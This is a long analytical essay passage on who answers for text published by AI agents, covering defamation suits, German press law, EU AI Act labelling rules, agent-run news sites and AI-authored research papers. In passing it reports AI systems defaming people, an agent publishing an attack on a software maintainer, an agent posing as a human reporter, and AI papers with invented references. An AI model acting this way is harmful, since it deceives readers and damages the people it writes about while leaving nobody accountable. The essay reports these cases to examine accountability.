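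Two later cases have survived attempts to end them early. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed against Google over 22 AI outputs, many of which falsely accused him of sexual assault or other crimes. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had decided it on evidence, whereas Starbuck needed only to show that his claim could conceivably succeed. Starbuck alleges that he sent Google's legal department two written notices before any of the 22 outputs appeared. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling does not settle that question. Starbuck had earlier brought and dropped a similar case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

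In the other case, James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence. Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September and that Keene filed an amended complaint the next month.

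The Munich Regional Court went further in May 2026 and held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The overviews had linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the sources, but the judges called the overview "a self-contained statement", as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal.

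Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, may offer an operator little help. Law professor Eugene Volokh explains in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) why the law does not protect AI-generated content. An operator would likewise struggle to name another person who supplied the agent's words.

The requirement to prove actual malice could be the operator's best protection. Adams explains that a public figure suing an organisation must ultimately prove the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the publication. An operator who never read the article had no belief about whether it was true, so a public figure would have to show that the operator knew the agent was likely to publish falsehoods, perhaps because it had done so before. An operator could therefore become harder to sue by reading less, although the duty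 of oversight requires the opposite. A private claimant, who can generally win by proving negligence, would not face this obstacle.

### The model developer's share

In these cases, OpenAI and Google trained the models, ran the services and displayed the answers, so the courts did not have to decide which of those activities made a company responsible. When an agent publishes, the developer still supplies the model, but the operator takes over some of the other activities and chooses the subject, the account and the audience.

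In *Walters*, the journalist who read the false summary had also seen the warnings that helped OpenAI. An operator who sets up an agent may see the same warnings, but the people who read its articles do not. An operator who has seen them is publishing text they know may be wrong to readers who may not know that. This is a strong reason to hold the operator responsible before the developer. Another is that the operator can stop one agent without affecting anyone else's.

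Developers still share responsibility. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that US courts should hold the makers of chatbots accountable for the harm they cause. The argument applies to agents most easily when the fault lies in the model. If a model keeps producing the same false accusation about one person, many operators' agents may repeat it, and no single operator can correct it at the source. Starbuck's allegation about the two notices matters because a developer that knows of a specific falsehood and can suppress it is in a different position from one that knows only that models make mistakes. The operator would remain responsible for publishing the accusation unread, even if the developer is also at fault.

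Proving the developer's share may be difficult. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so Shambaugh would have had to find out which model produced the post before he could ask what its developer knew. But he could see at once which site was hosting the post.

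## The view that the publisher answers for the text

On the second view, the publisher is the author of record because it decides to publish the text, whoever or whatever composed it. A newspaper makes that decision when it chooses what to print and issues it under its own title. GitHub made no such decision about the attack on Shambaugh, which it hosted but had not commissioned, chosen or read.

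Newspapers have long answered for text by unnamed writers. Their editorials usually appear unsigned, and The Economist prints most of its articles without bylines. A reader who finds a mistake in one of these pieces can write to the paper, which can look into it, print a correction and pay any damages. The reader doesn't need to know who wrote the piece. On this view, the reader would be no worse off if an agent had written it.

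A publisher is also easier to hold to account than a lone operator. It has an address, usually some money, and control over its own pages, and it remains after a writer leaves. When Ars Technica published false quotations, Edwards could explain how they happened, but the site had to withdraw the article and apologise to its readers.

However, somebody wrote the unsigned editorial and an editor read it before it went to print, so the newspaper can ask them where a claim came from. A publisher that releases an agent's articles unread has nobody to ask. It is accountable, because it can pay damages and delete the page, but it can't explain the article any better than an absent operator could. The strength of this view therefore depends on whether publishers have a duty to have somebody read what they publish. German press law comes close to imposing that duty, while the EU's AI Act lets publishers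 avoid it.

### Germany's responsible editors

The press laws of the German states require newspapers and magazines to name a responsible editor in the imprint, the notice that identifies the publisher. Under most of these laws, prosecutors can charge a responsible editor who deliberately or negligently fails to keep criminal content out of the publication. An editor can hardly meet that duty without reading the publication or having someone else read it.

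Section 18 of the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement between the German states that took effect in 2020, has a similar rule for websites with journalistic and editorial content. The site must give the name and address of a responsible person. If it names several, it must say which part of the site each one covers. The person must live in Germany, have full legal capacity, be open to criminal prosecution without restriction, and not have been barred from public office by a court. These conditions rule out both AI agents and companies. The same section requires a label on automated posts from social media accounts that appear to be run by a person.

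A rule that requires a publication to name a responsible person can still produce someone who is responsible in name only. In the German Empire, newspapers that expected trouble with the authorities employed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", whose main job was to serve the prison sentences while the real editors kept working.

If the treaty applied to the site in the clinic example, the clinic would at least have someone's name and address, even if that person had never seen the article. A court might first have to decide whether a site with no editor has editorial content.

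### Which texts the AI Act covers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to tell readers when AI has generated or altered certain published texts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how it interprets the rule. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

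A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. According to the European Commission, authority means taking responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how one uses it, and doesn't require technical control. The operator of an unattended agent is therefore not exempt just because they did not control its sentences. When a company runs the system, the company is the deployer, not its individual journalists. A hosting service that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer either. On an agent-run news site, the duty falls on the organisation running the agent, which is usually also the publisher.

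The rule covers a text that is published, aims to inform the public, and concerns a matter of public interest:

- **Published** means open to a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers, which excludes small private chat groups and a company's internal network.
- **Informing the public** means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts.
- **Matters of public interest** include politics, public health, consumer safety, and scientific developments that people may want to debate.

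The Commission's examples of text the rule covers include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and an AI-generated storm warning on social media. The rule does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. It would cover the false report about the clinic's licence, because that report gives the public information about a health service.

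The deployer must label a covered text clearly, no later than when a reader first encounters it. Readers must be able to notice the label without special tools, and a notice that appears only in the terms of use is not enough.

### The exemption for reviewed text

A publisher may leave off the label only if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility, which is ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. A company that accepts legal responsibility for an unread article must still label it.

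Under the European Commission's standard for review, at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power in practice. Checking the spelling, having an editorial policy, running the article past another AI system, or approving it after a quick look does not count. The Commission's examples of failure include a set of AI-generated articles that a second AI system edits and a human editor checks only for grammar.

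The exemption also covers only the version the editor approved. If an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off, the publisher loses the exemption and must label the text. A publisher whose agent updates articles as news comes in could lose it several times a day. As with ICMJE's final approval, an operator cannot sign off in advance.

The Commission says that the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be public and easy to find. A publisher may give them in its website's terms and conditions, but it may not hide the AI label there. The guidelines allow it to identify a company or a function, such as the editor-in-chief, whereas the German treaty requires a human being's name.

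The European Media Freedom Act uses "editorial responsibility" in another sense, to mean effective control over selecting and organising what a media service publishes, whether or not national law makes anyone liable for it. The Commission wants the two definitions read consistently but treats them as distinct. At a newspaper, the people who control what is published usually work for the company that is legally responsible for it. But the owner of an agent-run site may be legally responsible for articles that nobody there selected, so the clinic could sue the owner and still not learn why the site ran the story.

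The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For smaller businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority that enforces the rule in their country. The clinic could complain about a missing label, but a false statement in a properly labelled article does not breach Article 50(4).

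### Labelling instead of reviewing

A publisher that doesn't want to review its agent's articles can publish them unread and still comply with Article 50(4) if it labels them. The provision does not require it to name anybody, and the Commission's advice about publishing contact details concerns only publishers that claim the exemption. A complainant may therefore find a responsible editor only for articles that somebody checked, even though unchecked articles are more likely to need correcting.

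One could reply that Article 50 is about deception and was never meant to settle who is liable for a mistake. A labelled article can still be defamatory, and national press law may still require the publisher to name a responsible person. Germany would require this of a news site whether a journalist or an agent wrote its articles. This is a fair defence of the AI Act, but the clinic's position still depends on which country's press law applies, and not every country has a rule like Germany's.

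The exemption may also do less to encourage review than its drafters hoped. Adding a label takes almost no effort, while fact-checking takes time from somebody who knows the subject. A publisher that claims the exemption also risks a fine if a regulator decides that its review was too cursory, so a cautious lawyer might advise labelling everything, including articles an editor has carefully checked. Readers could then no longer use the label to tell checked articles from unchecked ones. Some publishers will still prefer to review, because a label could put readers off.

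Journalists have the opposite objection to the exemption. They think proving that review took place could become too burdensome. Publishers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Commission's voluntary code of practice. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists criticised measure 5.3 of the code's first draft. Under that measure, publishers relying on the exemption would have had to identify their editor-in-chief, describe how they review text before publication, and record the date of approval and the final version approved.

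The unions called this an unacceptable formalisation of editorial work. They argued that Swedish and Norwegian law already regulates editorial control, and that making an exemption depend on extra paperwork would let governments indirectly oversee editorial decisions. They proposed that regulators presume editorial control at media outlets already legally responsible for what they publish.

The final guidelines partly meet the objection. The European Commission allows media organisations to rely on their existing editorial processes and professional standards, and describes the code as especially useful to deployers that have no such standards. But it did not adopt the presumption, and a newspaper must still engage with the substance of each AI-generated text it leaves unlabelled. Publishers that don't sign the code may also face more requests for information about how they comply.

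The unions have good reason to worry about regulators inspecting newsrooms. But the records they objected to would be very useful to someone with a complaint, because a date and a saved version are the simplest evidence that somebody approved the text. An established newspaper can often reconstruct this evidence from emails and its publishing software. An agent-run site may have detailed logs of everything the agent did but no record of a person reading anything. Requiring publishers to keep the records but produce them only after a complaint would address much of the unions' concern.

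### Hobbyists and the people they contact

The view that the publisher answers for a text presupposes a publisher separate from the agent's operator. Many agents post to a personal site that their operator set up, so the operator is also the publisher and may have no editor, lawyer or insurance. The AI Act may not apply to such an operator, because it excludes individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity.

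An activity can be personal even if its results are published. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists making deepfakes and sharing them on social media as an example of personal use. The activity becomes professional if the person regularly gains economically from it, or if it forms part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work.

MJ Rathbun's operator called their project a "social experiment". The exclusion would probably cover them if they ran it as a hobby, but probably not if they were a researcher doing their job or a freelance programmer testing a product. Because the operator stayed anonymous, outsiders cannot tell which applies. The attack also appeared in February 2026, almost six months before Article 50 took effect. Shambaugh needed the operator's name, and a label saying that an agent had written the attack would have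 added little for readers who already knew that.

Article 50(1) of the Act could have been more useful to him. It requires providers, the companies or people that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission goes further for agents, saying that providers must design them to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, so that people know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. Neither the exclusion for personal use nor an open-source release exempts providers from this duty.

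On this interpretation, an agent commenting on a pull request today should identify its operator. The duty covers direct, two-way interaction, so it probably applies to MJ Rathbun's comments to Shambaugh but not to the blog post they linked to. The duty is also weak in practice because an agent can disclose only the name it has, and MJ Rathbun's operator had deliberately kept their personal data from the agent. Unless the provider verifies its users' identities, the name an agent discloses could be one its operator invented.

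### Whose name appears on agent-run news sites

News organisations that publish AI-written articles already differ widely in whether they name a person who answers for them.

| Outlet or persona | Name that readers or sources see | Real person publicly answering for the articles |
|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWire | Ryan Merket, its founder | Merket |
| The Wire by Acutus | No bylines; emails from an invented reporter, "Michael Chen" | None |
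| Aria Bloom | A fictional reporter, now labeled "AI Research Agent" | None, by The Fix's account |
| St. Pete Catalyst | "Cora Quantum", an AI persona | Joe Hamilton, its editor-in-chief |

Merket, a technology investor in Austin, Texas, launched RuntimeWire in May 2026. Roush (2026), in *When an AI news site breaks a story*, quotes a Wired profile that describes it as an AI newsroom with no writers, where Merket puts his own name on the bylines. In the profile, Wired also admits that RuntimeWire beat it by more than three hours to a story about OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody in the room when OpenAI employees revealed new details at a conference in Las Vegas.

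Merket explained in Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* that he had noticed a photograph on X containing a QR code for the conference's live captions and saved a transcript. He then gave the transcript to his system, which in his words "researched, drafted, edited, and fact-checked the story". Merket found the source and recognised the news in it, which is much more than the clinic's operator did. But the Commission does not accept automated checking as human review, so the story would qualify for the exemption only if a person had also checked its facts. RuntimeWire says on its ethics page that its pipeline "starts and ends with people", but does not make clear how much the people at the end do.

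Because Merket puts his byline on the articles, anyone who finds a mistake still knows whom to contact, and he has shown that he can explain where at least one story came from. The drawback is that readers ordinarily take a byline to mean that the person named wrote the article, when Merket owns the system that wrote it.

Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found that the news site Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months without a masthead, a byline or a named editor. An AI detector classified 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Johnston also examined the site's publicly accessible code and records, which showed that an AI reviewer scored each draft and proposed corrections. Somebody, presumably a human user, then marked the corrections as resolved. The median time between the first and last of these decisions was 44 seconds,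 and Acutus typically published the article ten seconds later. It published 42 of the articles while the AI reviewer's verdict was still "needs_revision".

If a person was clicking the buttons, Acutus could have said truthfully that a human approved each article. The Commission rejects this kind of cursory approval. Nobody can check the facts of a full-length article in 44 seconds, though a reviewer could have read the draft before those 44 seconds began.

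The system seems to have contacted sources as well. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes one such email in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. In February 2026, "Michael Chen" wrote to the group asking for a response to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. A Harvard professor who did give Acutus his views told his LinkedIn followers that a group of independent journalists produced Acutus. Under the Commission's interpretation of Article 50(1), an agent like Chen should now disclose that it is artificial and who it works for.

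A commenter on Johnston's article said they had pointed out factual errors in an Acutus piece about PauseAI and that the site never corrected them. Johnston had to infer who was behind Acutus. He connected the site to a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, partly because the firm's president had written or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to it, and partly because its articles often favoured the firm's clients.

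Johnston also suspected that a political group funded by OpenAI's president was paying for the site. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the evidence for a link to OpenAI circumstantial. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the group's spokesperson denies that it ever received money from OpenAI itself. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), both organisations distanced themselves from Acutus, which stayed online but stopped publishing. If a publisher hides its identity this well, making publishers answerable does not help the people it writes about.

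Someone can still answer for articles published under an invented byline. Tameez quotes a complaint from The Fix that behind Aria Bloom "nobody in the room has a name on the door". Cora Quantum is also fictional, but in WMNF's *St. Pete news org introduces AI reporter ‘Cora Quantum’* Hamilton speaks for the persona under his own name and says that a human reviews every AI-written story. If the reviews are as thorough as the Commission requires, the Catalyst is close to the traditional newspaper with its unsigned editorials.

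A real person's byline can also fail to ensure that someone answers for the text. Nota, a company that sells AI tools to newsrooms, ran a network of local news sites on which Poynter found plagiarised stories. One of the journalists involved accepted responsibility for his part. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026) reports that he had thought the sites were not meant to be public. Another journalist, whose byline was on 41 of the stories, declined to comment. By the time of that report, all of the sites were offline, which stopped the copying but left the reporters whose work had appeared there without a public correction.

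### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI trained the model behind the mathematics manuscripts it released in October 2026, set the model to work and published the results. A mathematician who found a mistake in one of these papers could therefore go to a single company, while the clinic would have to choose among a developer, an operator and a publisher.

The reports on the release credit the mathematics to an unreleased model and the publication to OpenAI. An organisation can be an author of record, although ICMJE would not accept a company's name alone. OpenAI did some of what the role requires. It withdrew the three faulty manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported, and no editor or court forced it to.

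OpenAI warned in notes accompanying the manuscripts that the level of verification varied and that results without a formal version might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). A formal version is a proof written in code that a program can check line by line. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 groups of results.

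OpenAI in effect took the labelling route, whether or not Article 50(4) applies to the manuscripts. It published them while telling readers that AI had produced the work and that some of it might be wrong. Unlike the publisher of an anonymous labelled article, it also attached its name and remained available to make corrections. A warning lets readers decide how far to trust a paper, but does not by itself commit the publisher to anything. The withdrawals are better evidence that OpenAI was prepared to answer for the manuscripts.

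The Commission's standard of review fits formal proofs poorly. An automated proof checker's result would not count as human review, yet the checker is far more reliable than a tired referee at finding a gap in a long proof. The rule makes more sense for news, where no program can establish whether a clinic has lost its licence. Even in mathematics, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, because a program can verify a correct proof of a different theorem.

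A mathematician who doubts a step in an argument also needs someone who can explain why it holds or concede that it doesn't. OpenAI's name on a repository does not guarantee that any employee can do this for each of the 722 manuscripts. For the papers without formal proofs, the model that wrote them may be the only thing at the company that can produce an explanation.

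## The view that the agent can be named as author

If only a model can explain a proof, perhaps it should be named on the paper. People who would name the agent make two separate arguments. The argument from accuracy is that the agent did the work, so any other byline is false. The argument from consistency is that journals already accept human co-authors who could not answer for a whole paper, so they have no good reason to exclude an agent for the same failing.

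Researchers have not settled whether an agent can be named as author. AI4Science, which organises workshops on AI in research, called its 2026 event "AI Scientists – Tools, Co-authors, or Founders?" and aimed to propose criteria for distinguishing these roles.

### The argument from accuracy

In the clinic example, the agent picked the story, gathered the supposed evidence and wrote every sentence. Publishing the article under the operator's name would mislead readers about who did this.

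The website *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025), for a conference of papers written by AI, argues that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide or minimise what AI contributed. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) object to a rule under which AI may assist but cannot be an author "even if it does 99% of the work". They compare an undisclosed AI system to a human ghostwriter, because both mislead readers about where the ideas came from.

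In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a case in which a researcher and a student write a paper together by email, apparently contributing equally. The researcher then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would remove the student as an author, but he thinks it would feel strange for the researcher to publish the paper alone. The accuracy argument explains why, since half the work came from neither of them.

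Fortnow also imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes its own. He names the person who built it as the author. He asks, but does not answer, what should happen if that person had only told an ordinary agent to go and be a research mathematician. The clinic's operator did little more than give an agent this kind of instruction.

The weakness of the accuracy argument is that readers take a byline to mean both that the person named did the work and that they will answer for it. If the byline names an agent, readers will be right about who did the work but will wrongly assume that the agent can answer for it. Publishers can also say who did the work without using the byline. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that builds research agents, puts a watermark on its AI-generated papers. A critic could fairly object that a watermark or an acknowledgement gives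 too little prominence to a system that did everything, but a line under the title saying that an agent wrote the text would fix that without calling the agent an author.

### The argument from consistency

Levy believes that many people named as authors on large medical studies could not answer for the whole paper. A specialist in data analysis, for example, may barely understand the hypothesis. If he is right, ICMJE's reason for excluding AI tools applies to these people too. Some sciences also use computer models that have developed over many years in ways nobody can now reconstruct, so no one can fully answer for results that depend on them. Journals still publish these papers and name their contributors as authors.

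In the panel discussion that Yan and colleagues describe, the editors asked whether a paper's authors could answer for every claim in it. If Levy is right, many respected papers have no author who could answer for all of their claims.

Levy sees three ways to make the rules consistent. Journals could drop the accountability requirement and grant authorship for a substantial intellectual contribution alone, but they may then have to accept that some AI systems already deserve it. They could instead enforce the ICMJE criteria strictly and move everyone who falls short into a lesser category, which Levy calls "authorship-lite". This would exclude AI, but also demote many people whom journals now recognise as authors and leave some large studies with no full author. The third and least disruptive option would be to require each author to answer only for their own contribution.

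This narrower requirement is also the best reply to the consistency argument. The data analyst cannot defend the hypothesis, but she can explain why she excluded certain patients and correct the analysis if she was wrong. Levy thinks an AI system fails even this easier test, because it cannot take responsibility for its own part. Journals could therefore admit that their current rule is too strict for people without accepting agents as authors.

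A large collaboration also differs from an agent working alone. When fifty people sign a paper, a reader with a question about one part can usually find someone to ask, even if nobody can answer for all of it. With the clinic article, there is nobody to ask about any part. The computer models that nobody can reconstruct are a harder case, because they leave real gaps in human science too. Those gaps are a reason for more care with such models, but they hardly justify publishing whole papers that nobody can answer for.

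Levy says little about why an agent could not answer for its own contribution. An agent asked why it excluded certain patients might give a good answer. Several teams have put AI systems in an author's position, and their experience is a better guide to what such systems can and cannot do.

### Rachel So, an invented scholar

Monperrus and colleagues, who work at universities in Stockholm, Montreal and Brussels, created an AI scholar to see how academia would respond. They called it Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and gave it a Google Scholar profile. From March 2025, they published papers under that name on subjects such as AI co-authorship and ghost authorship. They avoided medicine and the natural sciences, where false claims could do harm.

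The researchers' report counts 13 papers but lists 16 titles from March to November 2025. None appeared in a journal or on a preprint server, because the rules there forbid AI authors. They put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar could index them.

On 16 August 2025, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a paper, apparently without realising that Rachel So was an AI system. The project declined, and Monperrus and colleagues chose not to tell the journal's editor, so as not to disturb the experiment. The first documented citation of Rachel So's work appeared ten days later, in a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. Monperrus and colleagues think the student probably didn't know that Rachel So was an AI, because although every paper stated that Rachel So was an "AI scientist", the Google Scholar profile did not make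 this obvious.

This case is a problem for the accuracy argument, because the AI system had its byline but its name apparently led an editor to take it for a person. The researchers had considered a clearer name, "Rachel AI-Generated", but rejected it because they expected stigma against AI to reduce the papers' impact.

The name also referred to more than one system. At first, a script produced the papers using ScholarQA, a tool that summarises academic literature. The researchers later replaced the script with an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and kept the same name and profile.

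Monperrus and colleagues want publishers to develop rules for AI authorship, but they acknowledge that AI systems cannot meet an author's obligations to accept corrections and bear professional consequences. They signed their report as humans and took full responsibility for it, including the passages that Claude drafted. The report cites one of Rachel So's papers as a source on publishers' policies. A reader who found a mistake in that paper would have to write to the three researchers.

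### A conference that required AI authors

The Agents4Science conference, held online on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the remaining 253, human experts also assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

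In its FAQ, the Agents4Science conference describes the AI as "akin to a sole first author" and the human co-authors as advisers who could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback. The human co-authors had to document what they had done and complete two checklists, one on methods and ethics and the other on how much of the work AI had done at each stage. They could not reply to the reviewers or revise the paper, and the organisers made all the reviews public.

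The checklists gave a fuller and more accurate account of who did what than the bylines. Every accepted paper had an AI model as its first author, and 27% of them credited several models. But authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at all four stages, from developing the hypothesis to writing the manuscript, in only 23% of submissions and 15% of accepted papers. In 43% of submissions, people had done at least half of the work at one or more stages. Two papers could therefore list the same model first even though it had done almost all the work on one and people had designed the other.

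The organisers' software flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that human co-authors must check references carefully, even though the AI was the first author. Human co-authors of 14 highlighted papers also publicly described their findings and what it had been like to work with the agents. The Agents4Science organisers expected mistakes and encouraged the community to point them out, but did not say who would have to correct them.

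### Papers that agents wrote and people answered for

The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI developed with university researchers, wrote papers that went through ordinary peer review. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, say they gave it the theme of a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They picked the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three manuscripts unchanged. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones.

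One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The workshop had a fairly low bar, with an acceptance rate of 70%, and the team's own reviewers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

Yamada and colleagues then withdrew the paper. With the organisers' cooperation, they had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-generated submission, regardless of its reviews. They did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed how to disclose and evaluate automated research.

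*Nature* published an article about the AI Scientist in 2026. Eight people signed it: Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange, Yutaro Yamada, Shengran Hu, Jakob Foerster, David Ha and Jeff Clune. The byline did not include the system. It was accurate because people had written the article, and it gave readers someone to question about the experiment.

People can also sign a paper that an AI system largely produced, if they check it first. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes one whose human authors used a research agent to extend a method for training neural networks. They thoroughly verified and edited the manuscript before submitting it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it for a talk in the main programme. They call the agent a tool and remain responsible for the paper's methods and claims.

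In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out research on people. Their system, built by the Australian company Explore Science, designed a study of visual memory and mental imagery, set up online recruitment of 288 participants, analysed the results and wrote three manuscripts. Each manuscript took about 17 hours, excluding data collection, and cost about $114 in computing. Paying the participants cost roughly another $4,500. People supplied the psychological tests, checked the settings, launched the study and watched for messages from participants.

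Experts who read the manuscripts praised the statistics and the writing but found errors that a reader might want an author to explain. One manuscript gave different numbers of participants in different sections. Another was unclear whether the system had used its planned threshold of 70% or one of 65%.

Wehr and colleagues say that major publishers' rules currently bar such manuscripts. They note that a human team's supervision is sometimes worse than an automated system's built-in checks, so they want publishers to develop policies that "distinguish meaningful human accountability from superficial human attestation".

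They do not say exactly what counts as meaningful, but what they did themselves seems to qualify. They inspected the analysis code and reran it, and it reproduced the values reported in the manuscripts. A person who signed the manuscripts without doing any of this would have given readers someone to contact, but would have lacked what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant.

### What a named agent could do about a mistake

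Suppose the clinic article had carried the agent's name, and the clinic had written to the agent. The clinic would want an explanation, a correction or perhaps a full retraction, and someone to pay for the damage.

An agent's explanations may be as unreliable as MJ Rathbun's, partly because many agents keep no memory between sessions. A new session starts with only the text the operator or the software supplies. If the clinic asked such an agent about last month's article, the agent would have to read it as a stranger would and make a plausible guess. With a complete log of its work, the agent could find the web page the claim came from, but so could anyone else who had the log.

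Wehr and colleagues make a good case for keeping such records. Their system keeps a full record of its decisions and code, whereas human scientists often make choices that nobody writes down. An agent's work may therefore be easier to investigate than a person's, if somebody keeps the records and is willing to share them.

Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a log, because it can show whether a conclusion holds up but not why the agent made a particular choice the first time. When Wehr and colleagues reran one of their studies five times, the system reached the same broad conclusions but analysed and interpreted the data in considerably different ways.

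The model may also no longer be available. MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026) mentions three chatbot models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, that their developers had already retired or marked for retirement. A question to Rachel So about an early paper would now reach a different system from the one that wrote it. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts exists, but OpenAI had not released it when it published them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*, so outside mathematicians could not question it.

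Human authors also forget their reasons, change jobs and die. But those who forget can still look into a complaint and admit a mistake, and those who die often leave co-authors or an employer who can do so. An agent's operator could do this too, but the clinic would need to know who the operator was, and a byline naming only the agent would not help it find out.

Correcting the page is technically easier than explaining it. An agent with access to a website can edit or delete its own articles, as MJ Rathbun could have done, but only while its operator allows that access. In the research cases, people or companies decided what to withdraw, and the AI Scientist's developers did so before they submitted the papers. When OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts, it also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof, according to Retraction Watch. The model may have helped with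 the repairs, but OpenAI announced them and controlled the repository.

An agent cannot pay damages, and shutting it down would not compensate the clinic. The operator could also start the same software the next day under another name. If an agent's name acquired a bad reputation, readers might learn to avoid it, but the loss would fall on the people who had built up the name, and they could escape it by switching to a new one.

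Some of these limits could disappear if developers preserved old models and operators gave agents lasting memory and permanent control of their own pages. An agent with all of this might explain and correct its work better than many human authors do. That would weaken Levy's reason for excluding it, although someone else would still have to pay any damages.

### Credit without accountability

A byline can give an agent credit, because credit requires only a public statement of who did the work, which is why even a dead author can receive it. Accountability requires someone who has accepted a duty or been given one by law, and printing a name in a byline does not create that duty.

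For human authors, credit and responsibility usually come together. In *The sounds of science* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explains that being named as a co-author brings benefits such as recognition, promotion and funding, and also makes a person responsible for flaws in the work. He concludes that naming an AI system as a co-author is not yet meaningful, because it can neither enjoy the benefits nor assume the responsibility. He was right about responsibility, but credit is useful even if the agent gains nothing from it. If a system tends to invent references, readers will want to know which papers it wrote.

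According to Cao, people who work with AI take full responsibility for a text because they decided to publish it, while the public attributes some of its merits to the AI system. Making the agent a co-author could worsen this imbalance, because the agent would formally share the credit but could not take any of the blame.

Credit could instead go to whoever built the system. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects that, at least at first, the person, group or company that created a system will hold the responsibility and credit for its results. When an internal OpenAI model solved the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, the paper named only "OpenAI" as its author. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow accepts this but says a formally published version should list everyone who worked on the model and name a corresponding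 author.

Fortnow thinks that a model becomes a tool once a company releases it, so an outsider who uses it to solve a problem, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but need not make the company a co-author. This makes sense because the outsider now decides what to ask and whether to publish the answer. His view would also move the credit for an agent's articles from the developer to the operator, who may have done very little to earn it.

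A better solution is to record credit and accountability separately. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers declare which kinds of work AI did, such as designing an experiment or analysing data, and give the model's version and settings. Standards would also specify who is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. *AICID* (2026), a proposal to give AI authors unique identifiers, warns that accountability cannot be traced unless the identifier is linked to a human operator.

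Separate records would satisfy the accuracy argument, because readers would learn what the agent did and could judge its work by name. The records would also fit Levy's point about large collaborations, since each person would answer only for the parts they had checked. But the clinic's operator could not honestly complete such a record, because nobody had verified any part of the article.

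## The view that unread text has no author

If nobody has verified any part of an article, perhaps nobody is its author. On this view, an author must be able to defend a text's claims, so the clinic article has no author until somebody examines and adopts it.

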